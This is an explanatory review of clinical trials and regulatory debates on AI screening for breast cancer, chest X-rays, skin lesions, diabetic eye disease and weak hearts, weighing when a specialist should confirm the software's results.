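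Long waits for a specialist are an argument against only some sign-off checks. Macdonald and colleagues point out that even a small fall in specificity can overwhelm hospital eye services and delay other patients' treatment, so reviewing positives can shorten the queue. If the ophthalmologist spends two minutes on a photograph and twenty on an appointment, reviewing the original 168 positives takes less than six hours and saves about 24 hours of appointments. Reviewing the 832 negatives takes about 28 hours and leads to another 27 hours of appointments.

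Another danger of waiting is that some patients never come back. Suppose the practice tells people nothing until the ophthalmologist has confirmed a positive result, and loses touch with 10% of them in the meantime. About 9 people with the disease are then lost before the review, in addition to the 4 whose positive results she wrongly rejects. The check is now worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 6 times as harmful as a false alarm, down from 17 times. In a clinic where patients travel for hours or often change telephone numbers, the loss could easily be greater, and an immediate referral without sign-off may be safer. A programme can also keep the check and avoid most of the loss by booking the appointment before the patient leaves, then cancelling it if the ophthalmologist disagrees with the result.

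## Clearing mammograms, chest X-rays and skin lesions with fewer specialists

Most organised breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram. If software replaces one of them, a specialist still reads each mammogram. Chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions usually get only one specialist reading, so if software replaces it, no specialist reads the image.

### One radiologist or two

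In Norway, two radiologists each score the mammogram, and if either score is positive, the case usually goes to consensus or arbitration, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. In Sweden, two radiologists at a consensus meeting look at the images again and decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work involved. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 second readings. Double reading still misses some tumours. Earlier studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in 20% to 30% of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings.

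A programme can save most of the second readings by keeping them for the women most likely to have cancer. Lång's team tested this in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial within Sweden's national programme. They used Transpara, commercial software that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with cut-offs meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. The trial's procedure was:

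1. If the score was between 1 and 9, one radiologist read the mammogram. If it was 10, two did.
2. The radiologist could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologist switched on only after looking at the images without them.
3. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
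4. If the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram got the usual double reading.

The researchers showed radiologists the score so that they would recall fewer healthy women when it was low and overlook fewer tumours when it was high. This helps only if the score is usually right, since radiologists can also follow a wrong suggestion.

### What MASAI found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to double reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main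 outcome, the rate of interval cancers.

| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group. The 44% reduction in readings came from dropping the second reading for more than 90% of the women. Radiologists also often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra high risk. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision. MASAI is therefore good evidence for using one specialist instead of two, but it provides little evidence about screening without a specialist.

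The AI group had about 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result counts as non-inferior because the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more. The procedure is probably not much worse, and possibly better, which is still a good result given that it saves nearly half the readings.

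The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. The researchers calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the number of interval cancers. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but based on the rates, that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be tumours that the next screening would have found anyway, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may be harmless tumours, which still raise the calculated sensitivity.

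Hernström and colleagues point out that the AI group had no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most associated with overdiagnosis, and that many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Results from the women's next screening round would help show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

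The trial also compared two complete procedures, so it cannot separate the effect of the risk score from the effect of the marks on the images. It used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Only those with more than two years' experience were allowed to read alone.

### Replacing a reader, or both

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the software as an independent reader alongside two radiologists, who read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an AI score above a set level sent the case to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could then compare different combinations of readers on the same women.

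One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review. AI as the only reader found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more), which also met the study's standard for non-inferiority. Radiologists at the consensus conference still discussed the women it flagged.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these trials about whether AI can replace radiologists. Fredrik Strand, the senior author of ScreenTrustCAD, said in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final MASAI paper, said in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the study "does not support replacing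 health-care professionals with AI". The two statements are compatible if Strand means replacing individual readings and Gommers means replacing radiologists entirely.

The Spanish AITIC trial tested the more radical step of clearing mammograms with no human reading. The software classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers applied this strategy in parallel with standard double reading for all 31,301 participants, so nobody depended on the software alone.

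According to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr (2026), the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, more than the trial's non-inferiority standard allowed. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, but wrongly says the increase met that standard.

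For every 1,000 women, AITIC found one more cancer and raised about six more false alarms. MASAI found 76 extra cancers with only 7 extra false alarms. The extra false alarms in AITIC may depend on the type of image, because detection and recall both rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds up a picture of the breast in layers.

Researchers have not yet settled how low a score must be before a programme can safely skip the radiologist. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing that threshold, developed on 114,229 past mammograms from one American site.

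Results from routine programmes are mostly encouraging, though without randomisation it is harder to attribute improvements to the software. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for Denmark and Germany. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and the workload fell by a third. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at similar recall rates.

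The savings can shrink when the software does not read every mammogram. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covered 17,421 women who attended screening at NHS Grampian in Scotland. An old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, and the software's exclusion criteria ruled out another 1,260. These two groups made up more than a third of the women eligible for the study. A programme that had already given up its second readers would have had to find radiologists for their mammograms. Among the 10,889 women who remained, AI support led to 11 cancer diagnoses on top of the 106 from routine screening.

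England began a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years, to test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two. A specialist will still see every scan. The software reportedly analyses one group's images before the human readers see them and another group's afterwards (unwire.hk, *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核*, 2026).

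CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* puts the number of screenings at about 2.1 million a year. In MASAI, AI reduced readings by roughly 0.9 per woman. The same reduction at that scale would mean about 1.9 million fewer readings a year.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal, without a radiologist. It checks for about 75 kinds of abnormality and sends the X-ray to a radiologist if it finds possible signs of any of them. It received EU certification in 2022.

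Nobody else reads the X-rays that ChestLink clears, so its threshold has to be set very cautiously, and most normal X-rays still go to a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialists in chest imaging judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of these, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 with a critical abnormality. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so radiologists would still have had to read more than 90% of the total.

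About one in 13 of the X-rays that the tool cleared was abnormal, despite its 99% sensitivity, because 72% of the patients had abnormal X-rays. If the same tool screened 1,000 people of whom 80% had normal X-rays, it would clear about 224 normal X-rays and two abnormal ones. A tool like this is therefore more useful in general practice than in a hospital full of sick people, because it saves more readings and its "normal" reports are more likely to be correct.

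Radiologists' original reports on the Danish patients were less sensitive than ChestLink, identifying 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. An X-ray cleared by software is therefore not necessarily more likely to have a missed finding than one read by a busy radiologist. But the study used old images, so it could not show what happens to patients when no radiologist sees their X-ray.

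Oxipit's plan for introducing ChestLink starts with an audit of the hospital's past X-rays. Radiologists then supervise ChestLink's reports for a period before it reports alone. The EU certificate allows that last step but does not require it, and national rules may still require a human report.

### Benign skin lesions

British general practitioners send people with suspicious skin lesions to hospital on an urgent cancer pathway, and most turn out not to have cancer. DERM, software made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to identify the harmless lesions before a dermatologist has to look at them. Trained staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light, and the software classifies it. Patients with a suspected cancer or precancer go on to a dermatologist, while those with a benign result may be able to go home.

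When hospitals first used DERM, a dermatologist checked the images of each lesion it had classified as benign before the hospital discharged the patient (a "second read"). Some hospitals later dropped this check and relied on DERM's benign result alone. Lesions that the software is not designed to assess still go to a dermatologist.

The second read matters more for DERM than it does in MASAI, because without it no specialist sees the lesion. A melanoma wrongly classified as benign can spread before the patient comes back, and there is no next screening round at which it could be found. The second read also shows where DERM makes mistakes, so a hospital that stops it needs another way to find missed cancers, such as checking cancer registries.

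The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, conditionally recommended DERM in 2025. Hospitals can use it for three years while they and the company collect more evidence. NICE was particularly concerned about how little evidence there was on people with black or brown skin. The case for keeping the dermatologist's check on benign results is therefore stronger for these patients.

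### The American radiologists' objections

In 2020, responding to an FDA workshop, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the agency to hold off on creating a regulatory route for autonomous AI in radiology. Their definition of "autonomous" included software that identifies normal examinations, as ChestLink does. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports their reasons.

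The societies argued that nobody had established how to tell whether an algorithm would work at a new hospital. Published studies had found that many algorithms did badly on different patient populations, and scanners and imaging protocols vary widely. There was no agreed way to make sure that an algorithm stayed accurate over time. A radiologist can also take the patient's history into account and notice things that nobody asked about, such as a broken rib on an X-ray taken for a cough. The societies wanted hospitals to gain experience with supervised software before anyone removed the supervision.

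They did accept one kind of autonomous software. It would look for signs of emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis in scans taken for other reasons, and send the results to the patient's care team. If it missed something, the patient would be no worse off than without it, because the radiologist still reads the scan.

Two radiologists wanted AI to do their paperwork and leave image reading to people. The most direct reply is that radiologists also make mistakes, as Blackstone (2026), also a radiologist, argues in *AI Reads First*. "Paperwork never missed a cancer. The reading did," she writes. She is right that the reading is where a better tool could save lives. But she relies on the MASAI trial, which she summarises as "AI read first", and her summary makes it easy to forget that a radiologist then read every mammogram.

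Another reply is that patients may have no specialist available. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, the president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, says that more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030 and that patients face "long, anxious waits" for scan results. If a radiologist would take weeks to read an X-ray, it makes little sense to compare the software with an immediate expert reading. Harden expects AI to help as a second pair of eyes, but warns that it will not be a quick fix for the shortage.

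The societies' complaint about missing evidence has been only partly answered. There is now a large randomised trial of AI in breast screening with a radiologist still involved, along with results from several countries, but there is much less evidence on AI clearing images alone. MASAI also does little to address the point about different hospitals, because it used a single AI product and a single type of machine. The Grampian study suggests that a local IT system can be as much of an obstacle as the algorithm.

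### FDA's refusal to waive its review

A later dispute concerned software that radiologists use while reading scans. In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review, which requires a manufacturer to show, before selling a device, that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The petition covered software that detects abnormalities, helps to diagnose them or moves urgent scans up the queue. To qualify, a manufacturer would have needed prior clearance for at least one similar device. It would also have had to monitor its products after sale and sell them only to sites that trained their users.

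The American College of Radiology (2026) did not oppose the petition outright, but its comments to FDA passed on members' worries that the work of checking software would shift from FDA and manufacturers to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it. Small practices might have to take the manufacturer's word. If FDA granted the petition, the College wanted the main clinical users to be people who could interpret the images without the software. It also wanted public summaries of each product's performance and mandatory participation in an independent national registry. These are sensible safeguards, although the College could benefit from the last one because it runs such a registry.

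FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it. FDA's main objection was that clearance for one product does not show that the company can develop the next one properly. Its own files supported this. Over several years, FDA had put on hold every application under one product code for this kind of software, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results, even though many of the manufacturers had already had a similar product authorised.

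Neither outcome would have settled whether software may read images alone, because the petition assumed a qualified reader. But one of FDA's arguments applies to specialist sign-off in general. The petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective, because they also read the images. FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when the radiologist has to decide. On a screening mammogram, a physician may be unable to tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy. So even a specialist who carefully checks every result may not notice that the software has become less accurate, unless someone compares its results with later diagnoses.

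## Diabetic eye screening without a specialist present

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Many people notice nothing in the early stages, when treatment works best, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations even for patients who see well. Fewer than half of American patients keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). An examination often requires a separate trip to an eye doctor, but software that reads retinal photographs lets a general practice screen patients during a visit they are already making. The FDA authorised the first such product in 2018, four years before ChestLink got its European certificate, and no specialist has to confirm its results.

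### From the camera to the eye clinic

According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, three products have FDA clearance: LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. All three screen for "more than mild" disease, which means retinopathy beyond the mildest stage or swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina. American guidelines recommend a yearly check for patients below that threshold. Patients above it should see a specialist for evaluation and possible treatment.

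In the trial that led to its authorisation, IDx-DR worked like this:

1. A member of staff took two photographs of each eye.
2. The software checked within seconds whether the photographs were good enough. If they were not, the operator tried again, up to three times.
3. If that failed, the patient got eye drops to widen the pupils, and the operator had three more attempts.
4. The software reported that it had or had not detected more than mild disease, or that the photographs were still too poor.

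*Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) describes how two community clinics in San Diego that are testing EyeArt follow up on its results. Patients with a positive result are referred to a retina specialist within 24 hours. Those with ungradable photographs are referred to an ophthalmologist within 72 hours, because a poor image can itself be a sign of eye disease. Everyone else comes back in 12 months. The electronic record generates the referrals, and the patient's primary care practitioner, who usually could not have read the photograph, approves them.

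A patient who tests negative every year may never see an eye specialist, and the software may well overlook the same lesion each time.

### The 2018 trial of IDx-DR

Abràmoff's team enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and got four hours of training. A certified photographer then took widefield stereoscopic photographs of each participant's retinas and an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the retina in cross-section. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output. This is a demanding reference standard, because the photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images the software analyzed.

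The researchers could analyse 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The reported sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and the specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). These percentages differ slightly from the raw proportions because they come from a statistical model, which corrected the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of extra people with poorly controlled diabetes.

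Another 33 people, or 3.9% of those with a reading-centre grade, got no classification because their photographs were too poor. Ten of them had more than mild disease. If a clinic refers all 33, it sends 183 of the 208 people with more than mild disease to a specialist (88%), and the raw specificity drops from about 90% to 86%. If it sends all 33 home instead, it refers only 83% of people with more than mild disease.

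Most of the people the software missed could probably have waited a year. It flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease.

The trial could not show directly that the software was as good as an ophthalmologist, because no ophthalmologist examined the same patients. Abràmoff's team cites three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. The software's 87% compares very well with those figures, but the patients were different. The trial also gives reason for caution about laboratory results, because an almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on stored images.

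IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the study reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. According to the paper's methods section, an outside firm locked the software before the study and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

Studies of the newer products report better figures. Diaz's team, which includes employees of EyeArt's manufacturer, reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt in a trial of 942 people. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of AEYE-DS, which needs only one photograph per eye. Sensitivity was 92% to 93% and specificity 89% to 94%, and the software could grade more than 99% of participants. Several authors work for the manufacturer. They report more than 1,200 patients but appear to count 317 people twice,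 because the second study re-examined participants from the first with a handheld camera. The sensitivity in the largest study is based on 57 people with the disease, of whom the software detected 53.

Ranking the products by these numbers would be a mistake because results depend heavily on how the reference readers define disease. In a Dutch evaluation of IDx-DR, sensitivity was 91% by one set of criteria and 68% by another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review.

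### Stanford's test of selective sign-off

Researchers at Stanford compared three ways of reading retinal photographs from primary care: IDx-DR alone, retina specialists working remotely, and a hybrid in which the specialists re-read only the photographs the software had flagged. They judged all three against a retina specialist's in-person examination.

| | Software alone | Specialists alone | Hybrid |
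|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 69.5% | 95.5% |
| Specificity | 60.3% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

The software wrongly flagged about 40% of people without the disease. The specialists' review removed nearly all of those false alarms, apparently without discarding any true cases.

That last result is too good to accept as it stands. The same kind of specialists missed about 30% of the disease when they read photographs without the software. If they had also missed 30% of the cases the software flagged, the hybrid's sensitivity would have been about 66%. Perhaps they looked more carefully at photographs they knew the software had flagged. The result may also be luck, since the width of the confidence intervals implies that each comparison included only about two dozen people with the disease. The gain in specificity is much larger and easier to believe.

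Three retina specialists graded 6,904 photographs in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026), and the researchers compared each specialist's readings with the cases on which the other two agreed. As one would expect, sensitivity fell, from 91.7% to 88.4%, when a specialist read only the photographs that the software had flagged for diabetic retinopathy, but the specialist had to read only 7% to 8% of the photographs.

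Stanford's specialists would have saved much less time. Their software could grade only 62.5% of patients. If 10% of patients had the disease, it would flag about 28 out of every 100 and fail to grade another 37 or 38, so a specialist who read the images from both groups would still read about two-thirds of the total.

The high rate of false alarms does not seem to be limited to Stanford. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* found a specificity of 68.5% for IDx-DR, and slightly more than half of its positives were wrong. The problem also affects other products. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested DAIRET on 1,051 patients seen in 2025. The software flagged 271 people, including all 25 with moderate retinopathy. An ophthalmologist who checked those 271 sets of photographs could have spared the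 eye clinic more than 200 appointments.

### Australia, Baltimore and San Diego

In an Australian trial, patients photographed their own eyes in the waiting room, following audio prompts from an automated camera. The trial enrolled 863 people (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, 2025) at two general practices, two endocrinology clinics and an Aboriginal medical centre (OT, *Using AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy in Australia*, 2025). It was open to adults with diabetes and to anyone aged 50 or over.

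The researchers reported an accuracy of 93.3%, which also led the publicity, but this figure combines results for sick and healthy people, and most participants were healthy. Specificity was 96.1%, but sensitivity was 83.7%, so the software missed about one in six cases that needed a referral. As in the London study of eight products, the reference standard was human grading, which hides any errors that the software and the graders share. CERA's *AI scans accurately detect diabetic eye disease in Australian trial*, from the institute that ran the study, lists missed cases, poor images and patients not following up on referrals among the things to improve.

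Software can also help general practitioners who read the photographs themselves. The 2025 review mentioned above describes a Spanish programme in which general practitioners already did the first reading. After the programme introduced the NaIA-RD tool, these doctors detected more of the disease and kept their specificity high. The study covered more than 42,000 patients but compared periods before and after the tool was introduced, so other improvements may have contributed.

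*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) examined whether screening by software brings more patients from disadvantaged groups to an eye specialist. The study covered 3,745 patients of Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore, of whom 3,352 had been referred by primary care practitioners and 393 had come through the software. After adjustment for social and clinical differences, software screening was associated with more visits by African American patients.

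Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) presents this as a higher chance of referral for African American patients, 64.9% with the software and 44.4% without. Those percentages instead appear to be the share of each referral group that was African American. If the clinics with a camera had more African American patients, the raw figures would differ in the same way even if the software had no effect. The study was retrospective and included only patients who had already visited the eye institute, so it cannot show how many patients ignored their referral. One author is an investor in the company that makes LumineticsCore and sits on its board. Leong's team calls the analysis exploratory and asks readers to interpret it cautiously.

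The San Diego trial should provide stronger evidence because it randomises patients. One group has eye photographs taken at the clinic and read by EyeArt, and the other is referred to an eye-care provider. The main outcome is whether patients have completed screening after 90 days. Diaz's team expected the completion rate to rise from 59% to 69% and calculated that it needed 722 participants for an 80% chance of detecting this. UC San Diego's *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence* gives a planned enrolment of 848, but a later copy of the registry entry on Tundra Space gives 548. With 548 participants, the chance would be about 69%.

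The trial was due to finish in April 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early October. A higher screening rate in the software group would not be surprising, because its members are screened at the same visit when they enroll. The number of people found to have retinopathy in each group will be more interesting.

### Photographs that nobody can grade

IDx-DR failed to grade 3.9% of participants in the 2018 trial, but more than a third at Stanford, which used the same model of camera. The main reason is probably pupil-dilating eye drops. Nearly a quarter of the people the software classified in the trial had needed them, whereas Stanford's clinics did not use any (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*). EyeArt shows a similar gap. It gave a result for more than 97% of eyes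 in its main trial, but 29.4% of images were ungradable in an American primary care clinic that did not use drops.

Pupil-dilating drops take time and may blur patients' vision afterwards. Dvey-Aharon's team claims that only eye-care providers can give them, although the 2018 trial used them at primary care sites. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because its product rarely needs the drops.

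Older patients are more likely to have ungradable photographs, because cataracts cloud the image. If a clinic refers every ungradable case, at Stanford's rate the eye service gets more than 350 extra patients for every 1,000 screened. Most of these visits are avoidable. When Stanford's retina specialists read the photographs the software rejected, the share of patients with a usable reading rose from 63.5% to 95.6%. Having a remote specialist read these photographs before the clinic books an appointment may therefore be the most useful form of sign-off.

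Software can also grade images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a different product at an Indian community health centre. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts. The software returned a classification for 99.5% of all eyes, including all 21 with cataracts. A nurse would not be able to tell that those results were unreliable.

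### Eye diseases the software does not look for

A negative result from these tools means "no more than mild retinopathy", but a patient can easily take it to mean that her eyes are healthy. In the 2018 trial, the reading centre noticed enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. The software did not flag 6 of them, nor did it flag 13 of the 26 people with possible signs of age-related macular degeneration. A specialist looking at the photographs for retinopathy might have noticed some of these signs.

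Researchers are also testing software that screens for glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. *Prospective pragmatic trial of automated retinal photography and AI glaucoma screening* (Jan, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) studied glaucoma screening in Australian primary care. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Screening for Patients With Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Kuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial planned in Taiwan, in family medicine and care of older people. But screening for more diseases also produces more false alarms, and Abràmoff's team points out that the evidence that early detection helps is much stronger for diabetic retinopathy than for glaucoma or macular degeneration.

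Macular swelling is a different problem, because the software is supposed to detect it but ordinary photographs show it poorly. In the 2018 trial, the OCT scans found swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, but the Wisconsin readers could see it in the photographs of only 6. The software flagged 16 of the 19 as having more than mild disease. The product in the Indian study identified only 26.5% of eyes with macular swelling. Asking a specialist to confirm negative results from the same photographs would do little to catch missed swelling, but an OCT scan would help.

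Patients with blurred vision or floaters should not rely on these tools, because the 2018 trial excluded them and they need an eye examination whatever the result.

### Referrals that patients do not keep

Leigh's team pooled six studies of whether patients attended the eye clinic after a referral. Attendance was 1.89 times as high with AI-assisted screening as without it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The studies varied, however. Two compared patients whom the software had flagged with patients who had only been told to get their eyes checked, and a positive result is naturally more persuasive. Some programmes also telephoned patients or sent reminders.

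A randomised trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of giving results sooner. The software identified 275 people who needed a referral, and they heard either immediately or three to five days later, after human grading. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who heard later. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

If referring people on the spot does make them more likely to attend, that matters a good deal for specialist sign-off. Out of 100 people with the disease, software that flags 87 and refers them immediately would get about 45 to the eye clinic. A human reader who catches all 100 but whose results arrive a few days later would get about 40 there.

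*Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* reports that patients in Stanford's hybrid program had results within 48 hours when the software worked alone, but waited up to seven days when specialists were involved. Leigh's team reports that 35.5% of patients went to the university's eye institute after AI screening, compared with 12.0% after human reading, so most patients in the AI group still did not go there. The two groups came from different periods, and visits to eye doctors elsewhere were not counted, so the software's real advantage may be smaller.

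No trial has yet shown that this kind of screening prevents blindness. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* estimated its effect on vision loss with a mathematical model. In the model, 1,535 of every 100,000 patients lost vision over five years if primary care offered AI screening, compared with 1,625 if patients had to see an eye-care provider instead, a difference of about one patient in 1,100.

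## Single-disease tools for general practitioners

A positive result from retinal software in primary care usually leads to a fixed next step, an appointment at the eye clinic. Other tools give the general practitioner an assessment that would normally come from a specialist, such as a warning that a patient's heart is pumping weakly or that a mole looks like a melanoma. The practitioner then decides whether to order a scan, refer the patient or do nothing.

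In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) looked for studies published between 2011 and 2025 in which clinicians had used AI on real patients in primary care. They found ten among more than 3,500 database records, and six of the ten were randomised trials.

Single-disease tools have had mixed results. Software that reads electrocardiograms led to more diagnoses of weak hearts, but software that searches health records for signs of dementia did not by itself increase diagnoses. A system for treating urinary tract infections was associated with a rise in successful treatment from 75% to 80%, but the study was not randomised. In a trial of prompts to offer preventive HIV drugs, 6% of patients started that care with the prompts and 4.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompts seemed to work better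 for clinicians who already looked after people with HIV, which weakens the case that such software can make up for a lack of specialist experience.

Only two of the trials measured outcomes that matter to patients, and neither showed a benefit. One, on childhood asthma, was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The other, SupportPrim, tested software that advised physiotherapists on muscle and joint pain by looking up similar past patients. Function improved noticeably in 59.7% of patients with the software and 70.3% with usual care. The physiotherapists used the tool little, and mainly to back up what they already did, so the trial is better evidence of how they used it than of how good its advice was.

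Jain and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on patient outcomes as low. They also found that few studies planned to measure harms such as false alarms, false reassurance or over-reliance.

### Where the benefit gets lost

An accurate tool can change little if clinicians don't use it, don't act on its results, or have no specialist to refer patients to. These losses multiply. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a tool has a sensitivity of 87%. If clinicians use it on half of the patients, act on 70% of the positive results, and can get 60% of the referred patients seen, only about 18 of the 100 reach a specialist through the tool. Raising its sensitivity to 95% would increase that to about 20, while using it on all 100 patients would increase it to about 37.

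Identifying the largest loss requires recording how often clinicians used the tool, what they did after each positive result and whether the patient was then seen. Few studies record all three. Jain and colleagues could not identify a common cause for the disappointing results, and point out that ignoring the software is sometimes correct. A clinician may know that the patient does not want treatment, or has another illness that would make it pointless.

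### Finding weak hearts on routine tracings

The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pumps out with each beat. A low ejection fraction is treatable but often goes undiagnosed. Doctors measure the ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but they cannot scan everybody. Software can estimate from an ordinary electrocardiogram who is likely to have a low value.

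*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports EAGLE, a trial of such software. The researchers randomised 120 primary care teams, with 358 clinicians, either to receive the software's results or to work as usual. The patients were 22,641 adults who had an electrocardiogram as part of their ordinary care, and the software analysed every tracing in both groups.

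A positive result triggered an email to the clinician suggesting an echocardiogram. The clinician decided whether to order one, but according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, she received more emails if she neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining.

Clinicians newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the other, a difference of five diagnoses per 1,000 patients (Mayo Clinic, *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*). The odds ratio was 1.32, with a published 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.61. The reported p-value of 0.007 implies a lower limit nearer 1.08, but with either limit the effect is probably real and could be small.

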